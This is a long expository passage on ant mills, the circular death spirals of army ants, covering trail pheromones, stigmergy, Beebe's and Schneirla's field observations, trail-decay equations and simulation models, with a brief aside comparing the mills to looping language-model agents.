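# Ant mills: collective behavior that keeps itself going and serves no goal

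## Army ants, scent trails and coordination through traces

An ant mill is a closed ring of walking ants in which each ant follows the ants ahead, the scent on the ground, or both. The best-known cases involve army ants. A group of workers loses contact with the rest of the colony, its path closes on itself, and the ants keep walking, sometimes until most of them die, which is why a mill is popularly called a "death spiral". The American psychologist T. C. Schneirla, who studied army ants for nearly his whole career, used the term "circular milling". His 1944 paper *A unique case of circular milling in ants* compared the ants' rings with those that schooling fish form. Some mills fit inside a laboratory dish, while one that the naturalist William Beebe described in 1921 was about 370 meters around.

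The ants in a mill seem to behave much as they do on a successful hunt, following trails and nestmates. That is why writers on collective behavior often cite the mill as an example of coordination stuck in a useless pattern. Programs that react to one another's output can fall into similar loops, including language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results over many steps.

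### Army ants

More than 200 species are called army ants. They hunt in large groups and build no permanent nest, and their workers are blind or nearly so. The species biologists know best, *Eciton burchellii*, lives in lowland forest from southern Mexico to Brazil and Peru. Its colonies camp in a bivouac, a solid mass of workers holding on to one another's legs and bodies, with the queen and the young inside. Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson put the number of workers in a bivouac at 150,000 to 700,000 (*The Ants Chapter 16*, AntWiki).

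At first light the bivouac breaks up and a column extends from it at up to 20 meters an hour. No ant leads the column; workers at the front advance a few centimeters onto new ground, then turn back into the crowd, and others take their place. As they move, they lay trail pheromone, a scent that other ants follow, from the tips of their abdomens. A worker that meets prey lays an extra trail, which draws nestmates toward it. Workers also mark the route on the way home, more heavily than on the way out. A large raid can involve up to 200,000 workers. Schneirla, whom AntWiki quotes, described a front 15 meters or more wide and only a meter or two deep that usually kept within 15 degrees of its main direction, largely because more ants kept arriving from behind.

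Army ants lay scent on ground before they have found anything there, so their trails are evidence only that army ants have walked that way. Foragers of many other ants lay scent mainly on the way back from food, as *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow* notes, which makes their trails at least some evidence of food.

The other feature is that the colony regularly moves its nest. For two or three weeks, it moves to a new bivouac site at the end of each day, following the scented routes of the raid. It then stays in one place for two or three weeks while the next brood develops. A worker that loses the colony during the migratory weeks has no long-standing nest site to return to and can barely see, so it relies almost entirely on the trail and the other ants.

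### Stigmergy

Zoologists had long puzzled over how a colony without leaders can look organized. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe two camps that had formed by the mid-twentieth century. One treated the insect society as an organism with its own laws. The other, around the French biologist Etienne Rabaud, held that each insect works as if it were alone and that collective work is just many insects' individual work side by side.

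In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who had watched termites rebuild their nests, proposed that the half-finished structure itself coordinates the builders. When a termite adds a pellet of soil to a pile, the changed pile prompts that termite or another to add another pellet at a particular spot. No termite has to have a plan or pay attention to its nestmates. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek for "goad" and "work". Holland and Melhuish, in *Introduction to stigmergy*, translate the central sentence of his definition: "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it."

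Later writers widened the idea. Holland and Melhuish replace Grassé's "work" with any change an animal makes to its environment that lasts long enough to affect later behavior. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, describes work as leaving a trace that stimulates further work by the same or other agents. In this wide sense, a trace is any lasting change in a shared environment that affects what others do next, and stigmergy is coordination through such traces, without a plan or a leader.

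Grassé and Heylighen also both describe stigmergy as successful. In Grassé's English summary, the stimulus induces an "accurate and adaptable response", and in Heylighen's account, the mechanism ensures that tasks happen in the right order. Stigmergy usually turns out this way, but the mechanism does not guarantee it. Theraulaz and Bonabeau retell a counterexample, an experiment on a solitary mud wasp, *Paralastor*, that Smith reported in 1978. The wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. After the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance that normally prompts the wasp to start building. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first.

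The traces in these examples are of two kinds. Some are signals: an ant's scent mark does nothing except influence other ants. Others are the work itself. A half-built wall would stand there whether or not anyone responded to it, and it guides the next builder because of the state it is in. (Termites blur the line, since on Theraulaz and Bonabeau's account the builders' pellets also carry a pheromone. Their own division of stigmergy, into responses to more or less of one stimulus and responses to different stimuli, is a separate distinction.)

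I would expect the difference to matter most for how an activity stops.

The wasp stops after the fifth stage because a finished funnel provides no further stimulus. A scent trail has no finished state; it gets stronger or weaker, and ants follow it as long as it is strong enough.

### Feedback, evaporation and lock-in

In an example with invented numbers, ten ants a minute walk a path. Each leaves one unit of scent at every point it passes, and a tenth of the scent evaporates each minute. The scent at each point builds up to 100 units, where evaporation removes as much as the ants add. If traffic drops to two ants a minute, the scent falls to 20 units. If traffic stops, half the scent evaporates in about seven minutes and 99 percent in about 45 minutes.

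Now suppose the path forks and ants favor the stronger branch more than proportionally, so that the chance of taking a branch is proportional to the square of its scent. Two branches with 10 units each draw equal numbers of ants. If one reaches 12 by luck while the other stays at 10, it draws 59 percent of the ants, who add more scent to it, so its share grows further. This is positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause.

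Positive feedback needs enough participants to start. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain that when too few termites are building, a pellet's scent disappears before the next builder arrives, and no pillar forms. Above a critical density of builders, pillars can appear.

Negative feedback is the opposite process, in which an effect weakens its own cause. Black garden ants lay less scent when they meet nestmates on the trail or at the food, which may keep a route from overcrowding, according to *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow*. Fire ants reinforce a trail less and less as the food runs out, until both are gone. *Electrically Stimulated Fire Ants* credits this observation to Wilson.

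Evaporation requires no reaction from the ants, and it also favors shorter routes. A longer path takes longer to walk, so each ant passes less often and the scent has more time to fade. Argentine ants start with redundant trails between their nests, and *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes how the long ones evaporate first.

This sorting works while the routes are still competing. Suppose instead that the old trail already stands at 100 units when a stray ant discovers a short-cut and leaves one unit on it. Under the rule above, the next ant has about one chance in 10,000 of taking the short-cut. At ten ants a minute, the wait would be about 17 hours even if the mark stayed fresh, and half of it is gone in seven minutes. *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* reports that real ants also seem unable to switch to a short-cut once a trail is well established,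 because the few that stray onto it cannot compete with the traffic on the old path. In this state, called lock-in, positive feedback holds a group in one pattern although others are possible, or better. Holland and Melhuish give an example that involves no signal, a muddy road where the ruts pull each car along the course of earlier cars and each car deepens the ruts.

The same arithmetic applies to a ring. If 100 ants circle and each takes ten minutes to complete a lap, ten ants pass every point each minute, and the scent stays at 100 units, as on the busy trail. The lack of food does not lower the scent level, because these ants lay scent whether or not they have found anything. The level drops only if the ring loses ants. The number of ants a real ring needs depends on how fast real trails fade, which biologists have measured in the laboratory.

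### Following a trail and following a neighbor

The arithmetic assumes that scent holds the ring together, but popular accounts disagree about whether it does. In Discover Wildlife's account, a group of ants doubles back and creates a circular path, which the ants then follow by smell. In another common account, the ants lose the scent trail and follow one another instead.

Army ants can follow a scent trail with no ant ahead of them. In *Trail Following and Its Development in the Neotropical Army Ant Genus Eciton* (1972), Topoff, Lawson and Richards steeped 300 workers in ether and let the extract run onto filter paper spinning on a phonograph turntable, leaving a circular trail 63 centimeters in circumference. The ether evaporated within seconds. They then released ants one at a time through a curved tunnel that pointed them along the trail. Both mature and newly emerged workers followed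 it, though the young ants ran more slowly.

The course ended at 58 centimeters, just short of a full lap, so the experiment does not show that a lone ant would keep circling. The extract also came from whole ants, so it may have contained odors other than the trail pheromone. Still, a curved line of scent was enough to steer an ant with no neighbor to touch. In the forest, a queen can also follow the odor trail to the new bivouac during a move, even when observers remove the workers around her, according to AntWiki.

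According to *Comparative Quantification of Trail-Following Behavior in Pest Ants*, an ant follows a scent trail by zigzagging in and out of the vapor above it, detecting the vapor with its antennae.

Following a neighbor is clearest in species that recruit by tandem running, where one ant leads a single nestmate to a new nest site or to food. The follower keeps tapping the leader. Moglich (1973) describes experiments that replaced the follower with a hair. Two or three strokes a second kept the leader going, although a real follower taps four to six times a second. The leader carries her abdomen low, which suggested that she might be laying a short-lived trail. The experimenters sealed the abdominal tips of 30 workers in a colony of *Bothroponera*, which ruled out that explanation for the species.

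Other tandem runners may use both touch and scent. Basari filmed pairs and found that leaders press their abdomens to the ground, as ants do when marking a trail, more often than followers or lone ants do. Touch is still the main link between leader and follower.

Contact plays a part in recruitment among army ants, as it does among ants that run in tandem. Chadab and Rettenmeyer (1975), in *Mass recruitment by army ants*, found that a single worker can draw scores of others to prey with a chemical trail and a brief touch. An ant in a mill could therefore be responding to the trail, to the ant ahead, or to both.

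If scent sustains the ring, an ant that arrives after the others have gone should still walk it, and wiping the floor should break it up. If touch sustains the ring, it should survive a clean floor but fall apart when gaps open between the ants. The distinction between following a trace and following a neighbor also applies to other animals and to programs, because only a trace can still be followed after whoever made it has gone.

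### Four questions for each case

A mill, a foraging trail and a pair of programs that respond to each other all keep themselves going for a while. Four questions help tell them apart.

- **What is the trace?** It may be a signal, such as scent, or the work itself, such as a wall or a posted price. There may also be no trace, if each member responds only to its neighbor.
- **What renews it?** Ants that return with food renew a fire ant trail, so the trail depends on something outside itself. In a mill the only candidates are the circling ants.
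- **Whom does the pattern serve?** This needs separating from whether the rule behind it is a good one. "Follow a trail if enough pheromone is present" is among the rules of thumb that AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 10* lists for fire ants, with the explanation that such a trail will probably lead to food. A rule can serve a colony well on most days and still produce a ring that feeds nobody.
- **What ends it?** The wasp runs out of stimuli and the fire ants run out of food. A ring of ants has neither stopping point, which leaves fading scent, an outside disturbance, a change in the ants' own behavior, or the loss of the ants themselves.

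## Circling columns found in the forest

The fullest description of an ant mill in the wild takes up a few pages near the end of *Edge of the Jungle* (Beebe, 1921), a collection of magazine essays. William Beebe saw the mill on a river bank in British Guiana, now Guyana, where he directed a tropical research station. He measured the ring, timed the ants and kept returning until the ring broke up. He also described the ants as a doomed army with a guiding spirit, so readers have to separate his observations from his imagery.

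### Beebe's column

The column belonged to a colony that Beebe and his colleagues had just tried to destroy with chemicals, killing about three-quarters of it by his estimate. The ants, which his appendix lists as *Eciton burchelli*, had formed a bivouac beside the door of the station's outhouse. Beebe wrote that this was "apparently" the same colony that had camped there eighteen months earlier.

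Late that afternoon the survivors still managed to raid a small wasp nest and carry off the larvae and pupae. Late at night they were wandering about, "apparently lacking any definite concerted action".

At six the next morning, Beebe came across a fast, broad column of ants crossing the compound toward the beach. He traced it backward under the servants' quarters and through two clumps of bamboo to the outhouse. Later he followed it forward, down to the river sand, through dense undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank, and through light jungle to the outhouse again. After checking several times, he was convinced that the two ends of the column met on a fallen log a few feet from the old nest site.

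The circuit measured 1,200 feet (366 meters). In many places the ants walked six abreast. Most carried eggs or larvae, and many carried food, including larvae from the wasp nest.

Ants carry these loads when their colony is moving. According to AntWiki, a move begins around dusk, when workers that have been bringing prey home all day turn to hauling both the prey and the colony's larvae out to the next campsite. They usually finish by midnight, and a colony travels at most 100 to 200 meters in a day. Beebe's ants were walking in daylight, on a loop that was nearly twice as long as the longest ordinary move and led back to the place they had left.

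Other animals that live among army ants were walking the loop too. Beebe lists rove beetles, a round brown beetle, a tiny wasp and several small flies. The round beetle kept stopping to rest, and the ants ran over it. His party also picked specimens out of the column, including five species of rove beetle. The column carried on, evidently unharmed by small obstructions or the loss of a few walkers.

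### Pace, rain and the second day

Beebe timed the loaded ants at 2 to 2¾ inches a second (3.0 to 4.2 meters a minute) and concluded that one ant would need about two and a half hours for a lap. At that speed, however, a lap takes between an hour and a half and two hours. A lap of two and a half hours would mean a speed of about 2.5 meters a minute. Beebe may have allowed for stops or miscalculated, but he gives no explanation. Popular accounts repeat the longer lap time.

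Around noon on the first day it rained heavily for an hour. The column thinned until it had almost disappeared, but when the sun came out the lines joined up again and the circling resumed.

The rain was nearly a test of whether the ring could survive without a scent trail, but it does not show whether scent or touch held the ants together. Part of the route ran under a building and through a log, where a scent trail could have stayed dry. Ants that sheltered beside the path could also have stepped back onto it and found their neighbors again. The episode shows only that a ring of this size could lose most of its traffic for an hour and recover.

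The ants circled all afternoon and were still moving at midnight. By the second morning the whole column had slowed, and many ants had weakened and dropped their loads along the path. Their numbers kept falling, and the broad column shrank to a single thin line.

Beebe guessed that an ant had circled perhaps fifteen times. That would be a walk of 5.5 kilometers, lasting 22 to 38 hours depending on which lap time is right. If the ring had closed by six on the first morning, fifteen laps would end sometime on the second day. He mentions no time later than the second morning.

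### How the column broke up

Then one ant, "half dead" in Beebe's words, strayed from the ring along the beach. The ants behind it became confused. Several followed the stray instead of the path back to the outhouse, others came after them, and what remained of the column moved slowly down the beach and into the jungle.

Beebe thought the ant left the ring because it was exhausted. He wrote that no ant had turned aside from the path before then, even by an ant's breadth. He cannot have known this, because nobody could watch 366 meters of path, much of it in undergrowth, for a day and a night. Ants had probably strayed from the ring from time to time, and this one was unusual because others followed it.

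A weaker trail would help to explain why. In the invented example of the forked path, about one ant in 10,000 left an old trail of 100 units for a fresh mark of one unit. If traffic on the ring fell from six lines to one and the scent fell in proportion, to about 17 units, about one ant in 280 would take the new branch under the same rule. The slower pace would weaken the old trail further, and every ant that took the new branch would add scent to it.

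If that is right, the trail that held the ants in the circle weakened as ants dropped out, until a stray ant's trail could compete with it.

This explanation still assumes that the ants were choosing between scents. Beebe says they followed the stray's scent, but he could see only the stray and the ants behind it. They could have followed by touch. The confusion he describes fits either explanation, because a line of ants that depends on contact would also break where one ant left the path.

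### How the ends could have met

Nobody saw this ring close, but the column's route suggests one way it could have happened. The column ran down to the river sand and came back up the bank, so the water may have turned the leading ants around. Near the outhouse, they would then have reached ground their colony had recently marked and joined the start of their own trail.

Whether the ants at the front would have met others when they returned to their starting point depends on the length of the column. A full-sized colony takes several hours to move. At 2.5 meters a minute, a column that takes three hours to leave the nest is 450 meters long, so its front could complete Beebe's circuit and find nestmates still setting out. A colony that has lost three-quarters of its workers might leave in far less time, and its front would then have come back to an empty path, where only scent could have led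 the ants around again.

The same reasoning limits the size of a ring that a small group can form. A few hundred ants do not make a column hundreds of meters long. They can close a loop through contact only if the loop is small, or through scent only if the start of the trail is still strong enough to follow when the first ants return to it.

### Schneirla's ring in Panama

Schneirla's 1944 paper is about a small ring of this kind. He found it on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where he did most of his fieldwork. The ants were *Eciton praedator*, now called *Labidus praedator*. Like Beebe's ants, this species hunts in broad swarms, but it camps underground, according to AntScout's *Labidus praedator*, a page for ant keepers.

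According to Paws and Claws' popular account, *watch ants enter a cultish death spiral vortex without explanation*, Schneirla came across several hundred circling ants in 1936. They kept going for a full day, however hard it rained. Most were dead before morning, and a handful were still walking the circle, weak and close to death.

The page makes other mistakes, so I would not rely on its exact figures. It says that science discovered milling only in 1936, fifteen years after Beebe's book, and it gives Beebe's 1,200 feet as the distance across the ring, when he had measured the distance around it. Its account of the deaths has somewhat better support. A biologist whom New Statesman quotes also writes that the ants run in a densely packed circle until they all die of exhaustion, and cites a later work by Schneirla, from 1971.

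The same biologist, citing the 1944 paper, says a mill starts when something disturbs the ants' scent communication and isolates a group of foragers from the main column of the raid. Rain is an obvious candidate, since an hour of it nearly dissolved Beebe's column. But Schneirla titled his discussion of how the mill began "Probable initiation", which suggests that he had to infer it. If so, neither of the two main field cases includes an observation of the ring forming.

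Schneirla attributed the ring's persistence to trail following. He discussed circular columns together with "stereotypy", the repetition of one fixed response, and compared them with the circular trails of processionary caterpillars.

Ordinary trail following can explain a mill without any special circling behavior. On a normal raid, an ant eventually reaches prey, the swarm or the bivouac, and each changes what the ant does next. An ant in a ring meets only more trail and more nestmates, which both prompt it to keep walking.

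Beebe's long column almost vanished in a downpour, while Schneirla's ring reportedly kept turning in the rain. Density may be one reason. Each ant in a tight ring can touch the next, so the group might hold together even if water weakened the trail. In a column spread over 366 meters, gaps can open wherever a few ants take cover, and the ants behind a gap need scent to find the way. Two storms of unknown strength over different ground cannot prove this, and the report of the second is secondhand, but the difference is what one would expect if ants follow both touch and scent, and the balance between the two changes with the size of the ring.

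### An earlier ring in the laboratory

Popular accounts differ on who first described a mill. EncycloReader's copy of the Wikipedia article credits a 1921 description by Beebe. A passage from the blog The Ant Room, reproduced in TYWKIWDBI's *Now popularly referred to as a "death spiral"* (2010), credits one by Schneirla from 1944. Both omit an earlier case that Schneirla himself discussed. The American ant specialist William Morton Wheeler had seen a ring of another army ant, *Eciton schmitti*, in the laboratory.

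Wheeler's captive ants formed a ring without a storm or a river bank, so neither is necessary. Their case also makes poison an unlikely general cause. In all the cases, the ants seem to have been separated from a functioning colony. One group was captive, another was a party of foragers cut off from the raid, and the third had survived the wreck of its bivouac. "Separated" fits the third group less well, because Beebe's ants may have been all that was left of their colony.

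### Do the ants circle until they all die?

Beebe's column broke up, and the surviving ants walked away. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) nevertheless uses it as an example for the claim that once a mill forms "there's no way to break the cycle" and the ants march until they die of exhaustion.

The passage in TYWKIWDBI is closer to the record, since it says that ants sometimes escape and that Beebe's did. But it also describes growing numbers of dead bodies littering the route, a detail that changed at some point in the retelling. In Beebe's account, the litter was brood and prey that tired ants had dropped.

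Beebe does not say how many ants died. The column shrank from as many as six lines to one, so most of the ants had stopped walking by the end, and many of them probably died. Others may have wandered off into the undergrowth unseen. He did not know what became of the survivors, and ended by asking whether they would die in scattered groups or come together and found another army. He does not mention the queen, who may not have survived the attack on the bivouac.

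A chemical attack the day before may have weakened some of the ants, as well as or instead of exhaustion. A healthy column might have lasted longer, so this case doesn't show how long a well-fed army ant can circle before it collapses.

If the retellings are right, Schneirla's ring fits the popular claim much better, because most of the ants died and the few survivors were still in the ring when the observations ended. So an ant mill can kill nearly all the ants in it, but the claim that "there's no way to break the cycle" is false. The field reports cover too few cases to show which ending is more common. Schacht's *Death Spiral of Army Ants* quotes a more careful video caption, in which the ants follow one another in circles "sometimes until they die".

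The dropped loads suggest that a colony could lose part of its next generation even if every adult escaped the ring, a loss that the popular claim leaves out. Army ant larvae cannot walk, so a larva abandoned on the path needs another worker to pick it up.

### How often mills form, and how many ants they catch

People who have seen mills describe them as exceptional. Schneirla, who had published on army ants for more than a decade, called his case "unique" in the title of his paper. Beebe called his "the most significant and spectacular occurrence" he had seen among insects. Schacht reports that the biologist Javier David Uzcategui Gonzalez, who filmed a mill at Simón Bolívar University in Venezuela, described it as "very rare".

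People rarely see circling columns in the forest. It is harder to tell how often they occur, because most army ants hunt underground, at night, or both. Even a species that hunts in the open by day would be hard to monitor. AntWiki estimates that Barro Colorado Island, which covers about 17 square kilometers, holds around 50 colonies of *Eciton burchellii*. If each colony lost a few hundred workers to a mill once a year, the island would have about one mill a week, perhaps lasting a day and covering a small patch of forest floor. Naturalists could work there for years without coming across one.

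The sightings are also a skewed sample. Beebe's ring passed the steps of his laboratory, and the Venezuelan one formed at a university. People may just notice the mills that form near them. But buildings, cleared ground and pest control might also make mills more likely, and Beebe's colony had just been through severe pest control.

The share of a colony caught in a mill varies widely. If AntScout's figure of more than a million workers in a *Labidus praedator* colony is right, the several hundred ants in Schneirla's ring were less than 0.1 percent of their colony. Discover Wildlife describes "many hundreds" of ants getting separated, which would be well under one percent of an ordinary *Eciton burchellii* colony.

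Beebe's ring was much larger, although he did not count the ants. If the colony had the usual 150,000 to 700,000 workers before the attack, between about 37,000 and 175,000 were left. Spread along the ring's 366 meters, they would have averaged roughly 100 to 480 ants per meter. In six lines of traffic, the ants in each line would have been about six centimeters apart at the lower density and just over a centimeter apart at the higher one, which seems too close for loaded ants moving fast. Nearly all the survivors of a small colony could have fitted comfortably into the ring.

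Even then, at a pace of 2.5 meters a minute, about 250 ants would have passed each point every minute. That much traffic could have kept the trail strong for as long as the ants could keep walking. Unlike the small mill in Panama, this one may also have held almost everything the colony had left, including its brood. Beebe's chemicals had still killed about three times as many ants as the ring could have contained.

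## Circling army ants in a laboratory trough

Beebe and Schneirla could watch and time their ants, but they could not tell how much scent lay on the ground or how long it lasted. In *The blind leading the blind in army ant raid patterns*, published nearly half a century after Schneirla's report, Franks, Gomez, Goss and colleagues (1991) used circling *Eciton burchellii* workers to measure how trail strength affects how fast ants run.

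The researchers were testing a model of swarm raids, not studying the mill itself. In the model, a raid forms through hundreds of thousands of interactions among workers, without central control. Many of those interactions happen through scent, so it matters how the ants respond to different amounts of it.

A ring is convenient for this measurement because the same ants cover the same ground repeatedly, with no prey or bivouac to distract them. On a straight trail, an ant soon reaches the end, and whatever is there affects what it does next.

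### Speed as a gauge of trail strength

Franks and colleagues found that the ants' running speed rises along an S-shaped curve as the trail gets stronger. Extra scent increases speed only slightly on a very faint trail, much more on a moderate one, and only slightly again once the ants are near top speed.

The same change in speed can therefore reflect different changes in scent. Near the top of the curve, a trail could lose half its scent while the ants hardly slowed down, but on the steep part, a small loss could slow them a lot. For instance, if speed there rose with the square of the scent, a 29 percent loss of scent would halve the ants' speed.

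Beebe's column slowed down on its second morning. Exhaustion is the obvious explanation, but a fading trail could have slowed the ants too.

The link between speed and scent also bears on the question of scent and touch. If ants in a mill responded only to one another, the strength of the trail should make no difference to how fast they run. So scent probably affects their movement even when they have company. (A crowded mill has both more scent and more contact, so a strict test has to vary the scent while the number of ants stays the same.)

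An ant's speed depends on its age as well as on the trail's scent. When Topoff and colleagues diluted their extract to make weaker trails, newly emerged workers usually followed in about the same numbers and for about the same distance as mature workers, but they ran more slowly at every dilution. Hunger or long confinement might also slow an ant, so an observer could mistake a young or tired ant for one on a weak trail.

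### How long a trail lasts

How long a ring can do without traffic depends on how fast its scent fades. Ant species differ widely in this.

In *Pheromone trail decay rates on different substrates in the Pharaoh's ant*, Jeanson, Ratnieks and Deneubourg measured trail decay by letting ants choose between a marked and an unmarked branch. Workers first walked to a sugar feeder 30 centimeters from the nest through a fork with only one branch open, until about 60 ants a minute had used it for 20 minutes. The experimenters then opened both branches and prevented further marking. At first, 80 percent of the ants took the marked branch on plastic and 70 percent on newspaper. The preference disappeared within 25 minutes on plastic and 8 minutes on newspaper. From these results, the experimenters estimated that the trail loses half its strength in about nine minutes on plastic and three on newspaper.

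*Myrmecina nipponica*, an ant that lays trails when it moves to a new nest, is at the other extreme. *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* reports that every ant tested on a trail up to four hours old followed it, and that trails seemed to have some influence for about a day.

A long-lasting trail would be useful to army ants, because they raid along a route by day and may move the colony along it in the evening. It would also give a circling column more time to return to its own scent.

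A trail's lifetime measured in the laboratory may not hold in the forest. The same ants' trail lasted only a third as long on newspaper as on plastic, and Beebe's ants walked over sand, wood and leaf litter.

### How much scent a ring can keep up

A short equation connects the half-life to the traffic on a ring. Let S be the strength of the trail at one point, q the number of ants that pass the point each minute, d the scent each ant leaves there, and k the fraction of the scent that disappears each minute. Then

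dS/dt = qd − kS

The left side is the rate at which the trail's strength changes. Each minute the ants add qd and decay removes kS, so S settles at qd/k, where the two balance. The busy path in the earlier example had ten passes a minute, one unit added per pass and a loss of a tenth per minute, which gave 100 units. Doubling either the traffic or the half-life doubles the final strength.

Mathematical models of ant trails use equations of this form. In Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet's *A one-dimensional model of trail propagation by army ants* (1995), walking ants add to the trails and the trails decay in proportion to what is there, though the equations track the length of the trails rather than the scent at a point. Edelstein-Keshet, Watmough and Ermentrout (1995) say in *Trail following in ants* that proportional decay is used partly for convenience, and that the decay rate depends on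 the pheromone, the temperature and other conditions. The rate k is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, so k is about 0.077 per minute for a half-life of nine minutes and about 0.0058 per minute for a half-life of two hours.

In their computer simulations, Edelstein-Keshet and colleagues instead have each point on a trail lose one unit of scent per time step. In their example, an ant leaves 8 units, so 25 ants in a row build the maximum of 200, and the trail is gone 200 steps after the ants abandon it. A ring would disappear at a definite time under this rule, while under proportional decay it would only get fainter, and its end would depend on the faintest trail an ant will follow.

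If ants stop using a settled trail, q falls to zero and only decay remains. The trail's strength after t minutes is then its original strength multiplied by e^(−kt). The table shows how much would remain after one hour, which is how long rain fell on Beebe's column, and after two and a half hours, which is the time he gave for one lap. The nine-minute half-life comes from Pharaoh's ants on plastic, and the two longer half-lives are invented.

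| Half-life | Left after an hour | Left after two and a half hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 42% |

If the trail's scent had a half-life of two hours and rain did not wash it away, Beebe's ants could have sheltered for an hour and returned to find most of the scent left. In the open stretches, though, rain may well have washed it away. If the half-life was nine minutes, almost no scent would have remained, and the ants could have re-formed the ring only if enough of them had stayed on the path to keep it marked or to lead the others.

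The lap time also determines how much scent a single ant can build up on the trail. If the scent has a half-life of two hours, an ant circling alone on a small ring at 12 seconds a lap would lose almost none of it between laps, and if it kept going long enough, its marks would build up to the equivalent of about 870 fresh ones. On Beebe's circuit, at two and a half hours a lap, over half of each mark would fade before a lone ant returned, so the scent at any point would never exceed that of two fresh marks.

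The number of ants a ring needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length. At the same walking speed, 100 ants on a ring one meter around pass each point as often as 36,600 ants on Beebe's circuit. That number is close to the low estimate for his column. If each ant left the same amount of scent per pass, the two trails would be about equally strong, although Beebe's ants spread their scent over a wide path.

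Calculating the smallest number of army ants that could keep a ring going would require knowing the faintest trail they will follow. Edelstein-Keshet and colleagues cite Bossert and Wilson's calculation that the trail behind a single walking fire ant, *Solenopsis saevissima*, becomes imperceptible after roughly 28 centimeters. Three evenly spaced fire ants could therefore cover a ring 75 centimeters around without a gap, while Beebe's circuit would take about 1,300. Army ants would need fewer if the trail behind each one stays perceptible for longer.

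The equation also shows how quickly a new ring approaches full strength. With steady traffic, the ring has half its final scent after one half-life and 90 percent after a little over three. If the half-life is two hours, a new mill is much weaker than it will be the next morning, so it is probably easiest to break up soon after it forms.

As a ring dies out, its trail stays stronger for a while than the remaining traffic could maintain. If traffic suddenly fell to a sixth of its old level, a trail with the same two-hour half-life would still have 76 percent of its old strength after an hour and 52 percent after two and a half hours. The column on Beebe's river bank thinned over a night, long enough for most of the surplus scent to fade.

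The equation simplifies by treating q as fixed, but ants speed up on a strong trail, and faster ants pass each point more often. A ring could therefore strengthen itself even if no ant joins it, depending on how the ants lay scent. If each ant leaves a fixed amount per meter, faster laps add more scent, up to the ants' top speed. If each releases scent at a constant rate per minute, as Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet assume, a faster ant passes each point more often but leaves less scent each time, and the two effects cancel out. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet also note that there is "very little information" about the rates at which ants lay trails and trails decay.

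### Ants that lose the trail

Ants can lose a trail even when it is strong enough to detect. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet use Calenbuhr's estimate that a follower loses its trail about once a minute, and they take its pace to be 2 to 3 meters a minute, based on Schneirla's measurements. At those rates, an ant would follow the trail for only a few meters at a time, and would lose it and have to find it again about 120 to 180 times in one lap of Beebe's circuit.

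That sounds like far too many chances to escape, and it probably is if the estimate applies to a busy column. Edelstein-Keshet and colleagues assume that ants stay on a trail better when it is stronger. In one version of their model, the rate at which ants lose the trail is

E × e^(−b × traffic)

where E is the rate on the weakest trail, traffic is the number of followers per unit length, and b says how strongly the ants respond to it. When the traffic reaches 1/b, an ant loses the trail 37 percent as often as on a nearly empty one. At three times that traffic it loses the trail only 5 percent as often, or once in about 20 minutes instead of once a minute.

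This adds a second positive feedback to the one in the trail equation. More ants make a stronger trail, and a stronger trail keeps more of its ants. The same process can speed up a collapse, because each ant that drops out makes the rest more likely to stray. The researchers assume this link between trail strength and straying, and cite earlier experiments in which ants lost weaker trails more readily. They leave open whether the ants are sensing scent or frequent contact with other ants, so the formula would work for a ring held together by either.

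### Traffic in both directions

Scent alone would not make every ant in a mill walk the same way around, as in the popular picture, because ants can follow a scent trail in either direction. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet say that army ant trails have no built-in direction, and that Schneirla thought the ants learned the direction of the nest by bumping into nestmates. They also assume in their model that ants heading for the nest early in a raid, when most are heading outward, soon turn around. A circular trail has no nest on it to show which way is outward.

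If Schneirla was right, the scent trail may keep the ants in a mill on the circle, while contact between them can get them all moving the same way around it. Computer models show how contact could select a direction. If Beebe's column began as a colony on the move, it already had a direction, so it can't show what a crowd without one would do.

### The same feedback on a raid

At the start of a raid, the tendency to follow the stronger trail helps the colony. Schneirla, cited by Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet, observed that ants leaving the nest form trails in several directions at first, and that the colony settles on one over about fifteen minutes. A colony that split its workers among every route would have trouble overwhelming prey or keeping a column together.

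This choice need not depend much on scent fading. If the scent has a half-life of two hours, a trail left unused for those fifteen minutes would keep 92 percent of it. But the trails are new and lightly marked, so a few extra ants can soon make one several times as strong as the others.

Edelstein-Keshet and colleagues found that scattered ants in their simulations could gather onto busy trunk trails if they were sufficiently more likely to stay on strong trails than on weak ones.

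On a raid, though, traffic depends on where ants find prey as well as on earlier traffic. Ants lay scent both on the way out and on the way back, and their return routes start where they caught prey. Franks and colleagues tested this by rearranging the prey in front of *Eciton burchellii* swarms, which then raided in a form more typical of other army ant species. Food can change the trails because ants that find it carry it home, but in a closed ring no ant comes back from anywhere else.

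## Computer models of circling ants

A ring of ants keeps turning only if the path closes, the ants stay on it, and most of them walk the same way around. Models can show which rules are enough to meet each condition, because modelers decide what their simulated ants can smell and touch. The best-known model of an ant mill explains the shared direction, but its path is closed from the start. In two later models, rings close by themselves, although the simulated ants never steer by touch.

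### Fifty ants on a closed track

Couzin and Franks (2003), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, simulated *Eciton burchellii* workers on a straight trail 50 centimeters long. An ant that walks off one end reappears at the other, so the trail works like a ring about 16 centimeters across.

The scent is there before the ants are. It spreads outward from a line for 300 seconds, and from then on its profile stays fixed. The concentration C at a distance r from the middle of the trail is

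C = Q / (2πDt) × e^(−r² / 4Dt)

where Q is the amount of scent per centimeter of trail, D is how fast it spreads and t is how long it has been spreading. With the values used in the circling runs, the scent is still half as strong nearly three centimeters from the middle, which makes a broad path for an ant 0.8 centimeters long. The ants add nothing to this scent, and it never fades.

Each ant compares the scent at the tips of its two antennae and turns toward the stronger side, with some random error. The stimulus S at an antenna is

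S = arctan(100 × C / Cmax) / (π/2)

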